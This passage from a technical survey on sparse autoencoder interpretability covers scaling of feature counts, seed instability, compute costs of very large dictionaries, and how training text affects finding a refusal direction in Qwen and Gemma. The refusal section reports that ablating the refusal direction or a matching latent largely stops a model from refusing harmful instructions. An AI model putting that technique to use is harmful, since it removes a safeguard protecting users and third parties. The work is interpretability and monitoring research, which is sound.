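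Their estimate of α contains a mistake. They sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire and measured how steeply the frequencies fall on a logarithmic plot. The slopes were −0.74 for a dictionary of 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one of 32,000. They inferred that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define frequency as proportional to *i*^−(1+α), so the slope is −(1+α), which gives α values of about −0.26 and −0.43.

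The correction changes which regime the estimate points to. An α of 0.5 to 0.7 is far above a β of 0.05, so common manifolds would take most of the latents. A negative α is below any positive β, so the number of features found would grow in proportion to *N*. The paper also suggests a more speculative estimate, based on how quickly language models improve with size. The table shows what each value implies if β is 0.05.

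| Basis for α | α | Features found when the dictionary doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope slopes, corrected | −0.43 to −0.26 | 2.0 times as many |
| Language-model scaling, lower estimate | 0.07 | 1.97 times |
| Language-model scaling, higher estimate | 0.34 | 1.7 times |
| Gemma Scope slopes, as the paper reads them | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.6 to 1.5 times |

If manifolds level off after a few latents, the answer is about 2 in every row.

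The corrected slopes describe how often latents fire, which can differ from how often features occur, so they do not settle the question. When a dictionary divides one common feature among a thousand latents, each latent fires far less often than the feature occurs. Heavy subdivision could therefore flatten the slope even if feature frequencies fell steeply. The model also assumes that α is positive. A negative α is impossible for an infinite list of features, because their combined frequency would grow without limit.

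The Claude 3 Sonnet thresholds don't clearly distinguish the two regimes. They fell about as fast as the number of alive latents rose, which can happen in either regime under the model. If features grow in proportion to *N*, the frequency of the rarest one found falls as *N*^−(1+α). If common manifolds take most of the latents, it falls as *N*^−(1+β). The number of alive latents rose about 12-fold between the smallest and largest Claude dictionaries. Proportional growth under Zipf's law, where α is 0, predicts a 12-fold fall in the threshold, and heavy subdivision with a β of 0.05 predicts a 13.6-fold fall. These would be very hard to tell apart. The thresholds do count against proportional growth with an α of 0.5, which would have lowered them about 42-fold.

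The experiments with varying strength are the best reason to expect roughly proportional growth. But they used artificial features, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. The uncertainty matters most to someone trying to list all of a model's features. For someone looking for one concept of known frequency, doubling the dictionary should roughly halve the threshold if α is near 0, or if manifolds dominate and β is small. In either case, subdivision only raises the starting threshold, which a test on small dictionaries would reveal.

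### Different seeds give different latents

Two dictionaries of the same size can also divide the same activations differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched latents across each pair to maximize total similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared, compared with 42% in dictionaries of about 33,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

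Overlap between dictionaries fell as they grew or used more active latents, and rose with longer training. The training method also mattered. In Leask and colleagues' smaller GPT-2 dictionaries, which used ReLU and an L1 penalty, 94% of latents had a close match in another dictionary of the same size. However, that test was looser because it compared only decoder directions. Comparing Gemma Scope dictionaries with each other can overstate overlap, because Google DeepMind started them all from the same seed.

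Many of the latents that appear in only one dictionary are meaningful. One in the Pythia study fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A model using that description to predict where the latent fires scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 to it and fires on short groups of characters inside longer words.

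A concept's lack of a latent in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the concept is too rare for a dictionary of that size, and even weaker evidence that the model does not represent it. Before calling a concept missing, a builder should search dictionaries trained from several seeds. If each of four runs had an independent 50% chance of producing the latent, the chance of all four missing it would be 1 in 16. Real runs may be less independent, because a concept that is hard to learn in one run is probably hard in the others.

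To study what changes between seeds, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared, using a decoder similarity threshold of 0.7. A latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

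The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They more often responded to fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. As a group, however, they were reproducible, because their directions lay mostly within a smaller region of activation space that changed little between seeds. The dictionaries seemed to divide this region in different ways. When a latent disappears between runs, the information it carried may still be present, spread across other latents.

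Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary by pooling latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. But this method is risky for finding rare concepts, because it discards the unstable latents, which tend to be less frequent. Keeping the whole pool and searching it would be safer. Martin-Linares and Ling's method has a similar bias. Over seven rounds of training a 65,000-latent dictionary, they kept the latents that most affected the model's next-token predictions, which a latent for a rare danger would hardly ever affect. Only 197 latents remained in both of the last two rounds.

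Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that even when the decoder directions are fixed, different choices of active latents can reconstruct the activations equally well. Matching directions in two decoders therefore don't show that the corresponding latents fire on the same text. They also point out that dictionaries often contain pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions, because latents cannot be negative. A variant that allows negative values needs only one latent for each pair.

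### Detecting subdivision

The quickest check is to compare each latent's decoder direction with its nearest neighbour's in the same dictionary. If many latents cover a simple curve, neighbouring directions should have similarities close to 1. Michaud and colleagues found few latents with such close neighbours in the Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one they inspected, the neighbours were dead, and many of the live latents fired on single digits or letters. A dictionary for the image model Inception-v1 had a larger share of near-duplicates, but these could be redundant copies, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage.

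In higher dimensions, latents can subdivide a concept without being near-duplicates, because there is more room between neighbours. If 10,000 latents cover a sphere in eight dimensions, the nearest neighbours have similarities of only about 0.8 to 0.95, depending on how evenly they are spread. A builder should therefore also examine clusters of moderately similar latents and read the text that activates them.

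Comparing a smaller dictionary with a larger one, as Leask and colleagues did, shows how many of the added latents capture new concepts. If most of them cluster around a few old latents, the larger dictionary is mainly subdividing concepts the smaller one already had. The right similarity cut-off varies; that study used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope.

Comparing when latents fire can give a different answer from comparing their decoder directions. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) show that two latents can have identical directions but never fire together, or perpendicular directions but always fire together. They also show that when a latent splits into several that share its direction and fire on separate parts of its text, the activation similarity between the original and each piece is the square root of that piece's share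 of the original's squared activation. If the San Francisco latent had split into eleven equal pieces in this way, each would have a similarity of 0.30 with the original. A cut-off of 0.7 would label all eleven as new, although their decoder directions would match the original's perfectly.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained with two seeds, using three measures that can be computed from the weights alone: the average similarity of each latent to its best match, the share of latents with a match above 0.7, and the share whose encoder and decoder matches also agree. Averaging over all latents can hide what happens to those that rarely fire, so it is worth computing the measures separately for them.

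None of these comparisons shows whether a particular safety latent has holes. For that, a builder can adapt the test that Chanin and colleagues used for first letters:

1. Train a probe for the general concept on labelled examples.
2. Find the latent that best detects the concept, then add others for as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. A jump when a latent joins the group suggests that the concept has split.
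3. Collect the examples that the probe classifies correctly but on which no latent in the group fires.
4. On those examples, switch off each active latent in turn and see which one most affects the model's answer. If one latent matters far more than the rest and its direction partly matches the probe's, it has probably absorbed the concept.

This test underestimates absorption because it ignores cases where several latents represent the concept together or where the general latent fires only weakly. The last step also needs a task on which the model's answer depends on the concept, which is easy to set up for spelling and much harder for deception. Even without that step, the examples from the third step are useful because they show which cases the general latent misses.

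## Projecting a frontier model's full feature count and its cost

Nobody has measured how many features a frontier model has. Published projections reach into the trillions, but they are educated guesses by researchers who built the largest dictionaries. The compute needed to train a dictionary of a given size is easier to estimate. Training one with a billion latents for a single layer would take about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by the most direct method, as much as training some frontier language models. Better software cuts that about sixfold, and designs that run only part of the dictionary on each token might cut it much further.

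### The published projections

The best-known figure comes from the list of limitations in OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the post that announced Gao and colleagues' dictionary. The post says that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may take "billions or trillions of features", but gives no calculation for this roughly thousandfold range.

Templeton and colleagues have no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contains, and they don't know how they would recognise a complete list. They think it quite likely that their dictionaries were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They expect that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more computation than training the model, and conclude that the field needs far more efficient algorithms.

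Two orders of magnitude more than their 12 million live latents would be about a billion, and Olah's factor of a hundred gives the same figure. Of these projections, only Olah's estimate from San Francisco's streets and cafés has a stated derivation.

Remarks like these can become numerical estimates when other people cite them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) says that large models appear to use at least hundreds of millions of features, and cites Templeton and colleagues, who gave no such number.

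Shi and colleagues think the question "How many features does the model have?" must be reworded before it can be answered. It could mean how many features a layer can store, how many a decoder can read back together, or how many the network can compute, and these numbers can differ enormously.

### How many features fit in a layer

Storage alone sets almost no limit, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width of the activation. A more useful limit also depends on how many features are active at once. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a layer of width *w* with *k* active features can handle about *F* features in all, where:

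log *F* ≈ *w* / (2*ck*)

The constant *c* depends on what the layer must do to the features and how reliably it must do it. The formula holds when *w* is much larger than *k* log *k*, so it is only a rough guide for real models. With a width of 10,000 and *c* equal to 1, it gives about 5 × 10²¹ features if 100 are active at once, but only 17 million if 300 are. The estimate is just as sensitive to *c*. When a layer computes conjunctions, such as "mentions AI and mentions lying", a poor choice of one threshold multiplies *c* by 4. This reduces the number of features to its fourth root, from 5 × 10²¹ to about 270,000.

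This formula is too sensitive to its inputs for us to estimate whether a frontier model has millions or trillions of features. Nobody knows how many features are active in such a model on a typical token, and we can't infer this from the number of active latents, because the designer sets that number directly or through the sparsity penalty.

Reading features back takes more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues review a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues on decoders that consist of a single linear map. A width of order *k*² log *F* is enough for such a decoder to recover every possible combination of *k* active features out of *F*, and for small *k* nearly that much is necessary. A decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each activation needs a width of only about *k* log(*F*/*k*), provided the feature directions are suitably spread out. For a billion features with 100 active,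 ignoring constant factors, the linear map needs a width of about 200,000 and the optimiser needs about 1,600.

Neither guarantee covers an SAE's encoder, which is a linear map followed by a threshold. A layer of width 10,000 could therefore hold a billion features that an optimiser could recover but an ordinary encoder could not reliably separate. This is one reason to consider methods such as matching pursuit and BeFOND, which find the active latents through repeated steps. However, the linear result describes the worst case, and ordinary text may contain few of the feature combinations that are hard to separate.

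The tightest limits apply to features that a network computes for itself. Adler and Shavit study layers that turn one set of features into another, for example by computing many conjunctions of two features at once. Their lower bound rests on a counting argument:

1. Choose a list of *F* conjunctions for the layer to compute. There is an enormous number of possible lists.
2. A design that can compute any of these lists, depending on its parameters, needs a different parameter setting for each one.
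3. Specifying one list takes about *F* log *F* bits, so the parameters must hold at least that many.
4. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and the layer has about *w*² parameters, *F* can be at most of order *w*²/log *w*.

At a width of 10,000, that is roughly 10 million features, ignoring constants. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares that construction with an earlier one by Hänni and colleagues, which allows small errors in each feature and corrects them as it goes. The earlier network computes about *w*^(3/2) features, or a million at the same width. Adler and Shavit's network computes more because it applies a threshold after every stage, which removes the errors entirely.

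Both the bound and the construction assume very few active features. Adler and Shavit can extend their construction to *v* active features, but its size then grows by a factor of about *v*2^*v*, which is far too large to be practical for *v* = 100. Trained networks must handle that many active features in some other way.

Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's parameter count is a good estimator of the number of features it computes. By the same arithmetic, a model with a trillion parameters, each holding one bit, could compute about 30 billion features. A trillion features would take about 40 trillion bits. This fits the "billions" in OpenAI's range better than the "trillions", but the true limit could be higher. Each parameter may hold several bits. The bound also assumes an arbitrary list of features, and a regular pattern could define many features with few parameters.

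A dictionary might find more features in one layer than the figure of 10 million per layer suggests. Most large dictionaries are trained on the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, so an activation halfway through the model can carry features from all earlier layers.

### Scaling laws from GPT-4

If a model had only so many features, one might hope to see the loss level off once a dictionary contained them all. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on models from the GPT-4 family, up to the 16-million-latent one, which they trained on 40 billion tokens. They found no such point. Instead, the error fell smoothly towards a floor. Their fitted formula for *N* latents, *k* of them active on each token, is:

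error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log *k* − 0.017 log *N* − 0.042 log *k* log *N*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log *k*)

The error is the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on *N*, so the error cannot fall below it. This table gives the formula's values, including those for dictionaries of a billion and a trillion latents, which are far larger than any that Gao and colleagues tested.

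| Latents | Unexplained with 32 active | Unexplained with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 29.9% | 23.1% |
| 1 billion | 25.0% | 19.9% |
| 1 trillion | 21.6% | 18.2% |
| Unlimited | 19.9% | 17.7% |

With 128 active latents, expanding the dictionary from 16 million latents to a billion would explain only about 3 percentage points more of the variance. That gain could come from hundreds of millions of rare concepts or from finer divisions of common ones. The error would look the same either way, so we can't use the curve to estimate how many features remain.

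The floor surprised Gao and colleagues because a large enough autoencoder can in principle rebuild its input perfectly. They suspect that part of each activation has little or no structure for a dictionary to learn. When they trained dictionaries on random noise, the error fell only as *N*^−0.04, compared with about *N*^−0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues cite a separate fit by Engels and colleagues, which gives a floor of 18.6% for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They caution that such floors are extrapolated beyond the measured sizes and do not prove that other methods would face the same limit.

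Larger language models also need larger dictionaries. When Gao and colleagues fixed the number of active latents at 32, they needed more total latents to reach the same error on larger models in the GPT-4 family, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. So a dictionary large enough for GPT-4 is probably too small for a larger model.

To measure what the 16-million-latent dictionary misses, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. The model's text predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A more common measure compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero, and it gives the same dictionary a score of 98.2%. Even a poor dictionary scores well on this measure, because zeroing the activations is so destructive.

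The 10% figure does not mean the dictionary has found a tenth of the features. Some of the damage may come from latents with slightly wrong strengths or directions, and some from whatever causes the floor. Gao and colleagues also lacked the compute to train the dictionary until its loss levelled off.

### The cost of a billion latents

The cost of training a dictionary is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training tokens. This estimate is for a dictionary with an even chance of containing a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. It makes four assumptions:

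- **Width.** Activations have 10,000 numbers. The developers of most frontier models don't publish this figure.
- **Dictionary size.** The threshold of one over the number of alive latents still holds at this scale, and no latents die, so the dictionary needs a billion.
- **Training text.** The dictionary needs 1,000 examples of the concept, and therefore a trillion tokens.
- **Operations.** Dense training, which computes every latent on every token, takes six operations per parameter per token. Two are for the forward pass and four for the gradients.

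The encoder and decoder each have 10,000 × 1 billion weights, or 2 × 10¹³ parameters together. The cost is then:

6 × (2 × 10¹³) × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

Developers seldom publish how much computation they used to train a current frontier model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so this dictionary would take about as much computation as the smallest models the law covers. Assuming the largest training runs of 2026 take around 10²⁷ operations, the dictionary would take about 12% as much computation as one of them, and separate dictionaries for each of 100 layers would take 12 times as much. Templeton and colleagues' expectation about the computation needed for all layers therefore holds even for a billion latents per layer.

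The other requirements are smaller or easier to avoid. The builder has to run the language model over the trillion tokens to produce the activations. For a model that uses a trillion parameters on each token, this takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 2% of the compute needed to train the dictionary, and one pass can supply activations for every layer. Memory is a more serious obstacle. At four bytes per number, the weights and the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight would fill 240 terabytes, the memory of about 3,000 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each.

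Computing all billion latents of the finished dictionary would take 2 × 10¹³ operations per token, ten times as many as running a language model with a trillion active parameters. But a monitor that needs only a few latents can compute just those, at about 20,000 operations each, so it could take little compute to run even if the dictionary took a great deal to train. Skipping the other latents works directly for ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries. TopK has to compare all the latents to find the largest, though Gao and colleagues show that a fixed threshold can replace this step after training.

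### Why the cost grows with the square of the size

To capture concepts ten times rarer, a builder needs ten times as many latents and ten times as much text, so the cost rises a hundredfold. If the rarest concept of interest has frequency *f*, activations have width *w*, and a latent needs *m* examples, then:

cost ≈ 12*wm* / *f*²

The table uses the same width and number of examples as before.

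| Rarest concept | Alive latents | Training tokens | Operations for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10³² |

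The last row is currently out of reach, so if the upper end of OpenAI's range is right, nobody will list all of a frontier model's features by enlarging today's dictionaries.

If the text grew only as fast as the *N*^0.65 trend that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, training compute would grow as *N*^1.65. But that trend, which they expect to break, would give the rarest concepts fewer examples as dictionaries grew. With 16 million latents and 40 billion tokens, a concept that occurs once in 16 million tokens appears about 2,400 times. Extending the trend from there, a billion latents would get about 570 billion tokens, in which a once-in-a-billion concept would appear 570 times. A trillion latents would get about 50 trillion tokens, and a once-in-a-trillion concept would appear only about 50 times. Stopping training when the loss levels off would therefore save money mainly by providing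 fewer examples of the concepts that a larger dictionary was supposed to add.

### Sparse kernels

Only a hundred or so latents are nonzero on any token, and multiplying by the zeros is wasted work. Gao and colleagues wrote specialised GPU programs, called kernels, that skip the zeros in the decoder and in most of the gradient calculations. Their implementation also splits the work efficiently between processors. In their largest runs, a naive implementation could be ten times slower.

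The encoder's forward pass stays dense, because training has to compute every latent to find which are active. That pass accounts for one sixth of the operations in dense training, so the kernels can reduce the total by at most a factor of six. For the billion-latent dictionary, they would reduce it from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is 2% of an assumed 10²⁷-operation training run, and a frontier developer could devote that much compute to a single layer if it judged the result worthwhile. Training dictionaries for a hundred layers would still take twice as much compute as training the model, and the compute would still grow with the square of the dictionary's size.

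### Mixture-of-experts dictionaries

Both the OpenAI and Anthropic teams suggested a more radical way to save compute, called a **mixture of experts**. A small network called a router sends each input to one or a few of many larger networks, the experts, and only those run. In an SAE, each expert would be a smaller dictionary. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies this to SAEs, and *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) proposes a version meant to make the experts more diverse and specialised.

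Suppose a router divides a billion latents among 1,000 experts and sends each token to just one. The encoder then computes a million latents per token instead of a billion. With sparse kernels, training on a trillion tokens would in principle take about 2 × 10²² operations, a thousand times fewer than before. Adding more experts of the same size barely changes the compute per token, so total training compute grows in proportion to the number of latents rather than its square. The number of parameters stays the same, though, so the memory problem remains.

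However, if an activation contains a hundred features and goes to a single expert, that expert needs latents for all of them. Common features, such as "this text is in English", occur alongside nearly all other features, so most experts would need their own copies. Sending each token to several experts or adding a shared dictionary for common features could reduce this duplication.

Rare safety concepts may be especially hard to learn when a router divides text among experts. A router that learns to sort text by subject would send a deceptive email about medicine and a deceptive comment in a program to different experts. If deception were spread evenly over ten experts, each would receive only a tenth of the examples. The builder would then need either more text or a router that sends all the examples to the same expert, and such a router is hard to build for a concept nobody has found yet.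 Tests of these designs should therefore compare frequency thresholds as well as reconstruction error, since a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when it splits the examples of a rare concept into groups too small to learn from.

### Training on what affects the model's output

A third approach tries to learn more from each example. Ordinary training treats an error in any direction of the activation alike, even if the language model ignores that direction. In *Circuits Updates* for April 2024, Anthropic proposes using gradients from the language model to identify the parts that matter. Let *g* be the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activation, and *hᵢ* its gradient with respect to latent *i*. The proposed loss is:

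loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ *zᵢ* + α Σ |*zᵢhᵢ*| + β |(x − x̂) · *g*|

The first two terms are standard. The third penalises having many latents influence the prediction on each token. The fourth penalises reconstruction errors that would change the prediction, which gives more weight to weak features that strongly affect it.

The Anthropic team briefly tried this on a one-layer model. The resulting features and those from the normal method seemed "about equally good", but the team did not consider this conclusive. Templeton and colleagues later suggested the idea as a possible way to learn rare features from less data.

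Other experiments reviewed by Shi and colleagues suggest that ordinary dictionaries waste latents on directions with little effect. Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the most variance in one model had almost no effect on behaviour beyond the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for it, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split the activation vectors for various concepts into two parts. The part that their method linked to the model's output contained only 6–7% of the variance. When they replaced that part with the corresponding part from another concept's vector, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the other part.

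Freeing wasted latents would help a dictionary of fixed size, but the new terms are still averages over tokens, so rare features still contribute little to them. The gradients also measure effects on predicting the training text, so a feature that starts to matter only in deployment might get no extra weight. If the method did reduce the examples needed from 1,000 to 100, it would cut the cost tenfold, and the same budget would then cover concepts about three times rarer.

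### Sharing latents between layers

The estimate for 100 layers assumes each layer needs its own dictionary. Many features probably persist from layer to layer, so separate dictionaries would learn them repeatedly. Templeton and colleagues also suspect that models spread some features over several layers, which would make them hard to find in any single layer.

A cross-layer transcoder addresses both problems. It is a sparse dictionary that predicts what later parts of the network compute, and each latent can contribute to several layers. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison by Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who traced the paths by which the input of an 18-layer model influenced its output and weighted each path by its strength. With a cross-layer transcoder, 61% of this influence passed entirely through latents, compared with 37% for separate transcoders. Both designs used 10 million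 latents in total, so sharing latents across layers captured more of the influence with the same number of latents, although 39% still passed at least partly through the unexplained remainder.

### The largest dictionaries so far

As of late 2026, the two largest single-layer dictionaries with published sizes still appear to be from mid-2024. Templeton and colleagues' dictionary has more latents in total, but so many of them are dead that Gao and colleagues' has more live ones.

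| Dictionary or collection | Model | Latents in the largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million (about 12 million alive) |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million (about 15 million alive) |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2.1 million |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | about 1 million |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | about 131,000 |

Recent open releases have mostly covered many layers and models with small dictionaries. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models, with 544 dictionaries of about 32,000 to 131,000 latents each. Together they contain about 37 million latents, slightly more than the largest Claude dictionary, but they don't cover rare concepts as well as a single dictionary of that size would. Under the threshold rule, a concept must occur about once in 131,000 tokens to have an even chance of a latent in even the largest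 of them.

The same caution applies to the title of a paper from Alibaba. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for three Qwen3 models after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. For the smallest model, each dictionary had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, so the count reaches millions only when added up across layers and positions within them. For the outputs of attention layers, replacing the activations with reconstructions gave less stable results with 65,000 latents than with 16,000 at the same sparsity. The researchers suggest splitting and absorption as possible causes.

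Training so many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, even when each one is small. Training the original Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the compute used for GPT-3, or at least 6 × 10²² operations. Training a single dictionary with a billion latents would take up to about 2,000 times as much compute with dense training, and over 300 times as much with sparse kernels.

A team looking for one concept can avoid most of this cost by adding more examples of it to the dictionary's training text. If the concept's rarity in that text keeps the dictionary from learning it, making the concept ten times more common would cut the cost a hundredfold.

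## Choosing training text so that the concept appears in it

A larger dictionary can eventually capture a rare feature, but only if the feature fires somewhere in the training text. Web text contains many stories about deception but few harmful requests addressed to a chatbot. Anyone training a dictionary to find latents for a chat model's behaviour therefore has to choose the text carefully. In the best-studied case, refusal of harmful requests, the choice of text mattered more than whether the activations came from the chat model or its base version.

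### Rare and absent features

Under the budgeting argument, the benefit of a latent is proportional to its feature's frequency. The benefit is small for a rare feature, but a large enough dictionary will still include a latent for it. If a feature never fires during training, a latent for it has no benefit, so extra latents go to other features however large the dictionary is. The feature also never contributes to the reconstruction error, so gradient descent has no error signal for training a latent to represent it. A latent could match the feature only by chance, or because a related feature has a similar direction.

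The feature may still fire once the model is in use. Suppose it then adds a vector of length 1 to an activation. This vector will usually overlap slightly with the directions of existing latents. Suppose it has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with each of three mutually perpendicular latents and 0 with the rest. If each of the three responds with strength 0.3, together they reconstruct 3 × 0.3², or 27%, of the vector's squared length, and the other 73% goes into the reconstruction error. If the three latents have thresholds above 0.3 and nothing else activates them, none of them fires and the error contains the whole feature.

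Someone reading the active latents might then see weak signals for fiction, warnings and quotations, with no sign that they belong together. The activation still contains the information, but someone relying on the dictionary would have no reason to look for it.

A feature can fire on the training text even when the text contains no examples of its concept. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, for example, learned their latent for Claude's chat format from interviews and other dialogue. A search that finds no examples of a concept therefore doesn't show that its feature never fired.

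### How much a clean sample proves

If a concept occurs independently on a fraction *f* of tokens, the chance that a sample of *T* tokens contains no occurrence is:

(1 − *f*)^*T* ≈ *e*^(−*fT*)

The probability of finding no occurrences of a concept in *T* tokens falls to 5% when *fT* is about 3, where *f* is the concept's frequency per token. Finding none therefore puts the frequency below about 3/*T* with 95% confidence. If a search of 40 billion tokens, the amount used to train the GPT-4 dictionary, found no example of a concept, a model that writes a trillion tokens of similar text could still produce about 75 occurrences.

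The bound becomes weaker when occurrences cluster. Suppose the 40 billion tokens form 40 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the concept takes up 100 tokens whenever it appears. Each document then counts as one independent observation, so finding the concept in none of them puts its frequency below about 3 in 40 million documents, or 7 in a billion tokens, which is 100 times the previous bound. The bound also triples if the search would recognise only a third of the concept's occurrences.

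Three examples are almost certainly too few for a dictionary to learn a concept, so for training it hardly matters whether the text contains three or none. The bound is more useful for judging claims about deployment. It applies only to text drawn from the same source, so finding no examples of a concept in a sample of web text doesn't show how often it occurs in conversations.

### The refusal direction in Qwen

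Refusal is a convenient test because researchers already know a direction that controls it. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that Arditi and colleagues found it by subtracting a chat model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the model's activations largely stops it from refusing. A good dictionary should be able to rebuild the direction from a few latents with clear meanings.

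Researchers tested how much the choice of training text matters by training two dictionaries on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a large collection of mostly web pages, books and code. The other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and various chatbots. All other settings were the same, and both texts were in Qwen's chat format, so the format alone cannot explain the results.

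Each dictionary reconstructed its own kind of text better:

| Training text | Variance explained on chats | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81% | 74% |
| The Pile | 75% | 81% |

These differences are modest, but the dictionaries differed much more on refusal. The researchers computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then tried to rebuild it from the latents whose average activation differed most between the two groups. One latent from the chat dictionary rebuilt the direction better than 32 from the Pile dictionary.

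The chat latents were also easier to understand. The two that rose most on harmful instructions fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and one of them often responded to sexual content. In the Pile dictionary, the latent that rose most usually fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and the next fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

The researchers also found the latent closest to the refusal direction in each of the chat and Pile dictionaries, removed its direction from the model, and tested the model on 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent reduced refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. Removing the Pile latent was less effective. That latent seemed to represent harm in general, and often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists".

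To separate the effect of the text from that of the model, the researchers trained two more dictionaries on the base model and tested them on the chat model's refusal direction. A dictionary trained on the base model with chats reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. Even a dictionary trained only on users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, beat the Pile dictionary on many of the tests.

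The cause seems to be rarity rather than complete absence. The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are much less common in the Pile than harmful text in general, so a dictionary with about 32,000 latents gains little by using one for them. Under the threshold rule, a concept needs to occur about once in 33,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting a latent in a dictionary of this size. A much larger dictionary trained on the Pile might therefore have had a latent for refusal too, but the experiment did not include one. The experiment also used only one small model and one dictionary for each combination of model and text, so some of the difference between individual latents could come from the random seed.

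### Refusal in Gemma and the reuse of old features

Web-trained dictionaries did better on Gemma 2 2B. Yeo and colleagues took Gemma Scope dictionaries for five of its layers, all trained on the base model, and continued training them on the same collection of chats. They compared the chat model's refusal direction with the dictionaries' reconstruction of it. The cosine similarity was 0.86 with the original dictionaries and 0.98 after the extra training.

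The square of each similarity is the share of the direction that the reconstruction can account for if scaled correctly, which is about 74% for the original dictionaries and 96% for the retrained ones. Chat text still helped, but the original dictionaries already captured most of the direction. One possible reason for the difference from Qwen is that the Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on billions of tokens instead of 400 million.

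Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that a base model's dictionary works so well on a chat model because fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and how they combine, instead of creating new ones. If so, a dictionary can contain the features that make up a new behaviour even if its training text has no examples of that behaviour.

They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on web text for six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Applying these to chats and then to the chat models increased the unexplained variance by only 7–8%. On tokens where the base and chat models had clearly different activations (similarity below 0.9), the dictionaries could still reconstruct the chat model's activations, but largely with different latents. Only 10–50% of the latents active in either model were active in both.

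For the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the latents whose activation rose most on harmful instructions, first in the chat model and then in the base model. They tried to rebuild the direction from each set:

| Latents used | Similarity, chosen in the chat model | Similarity, chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

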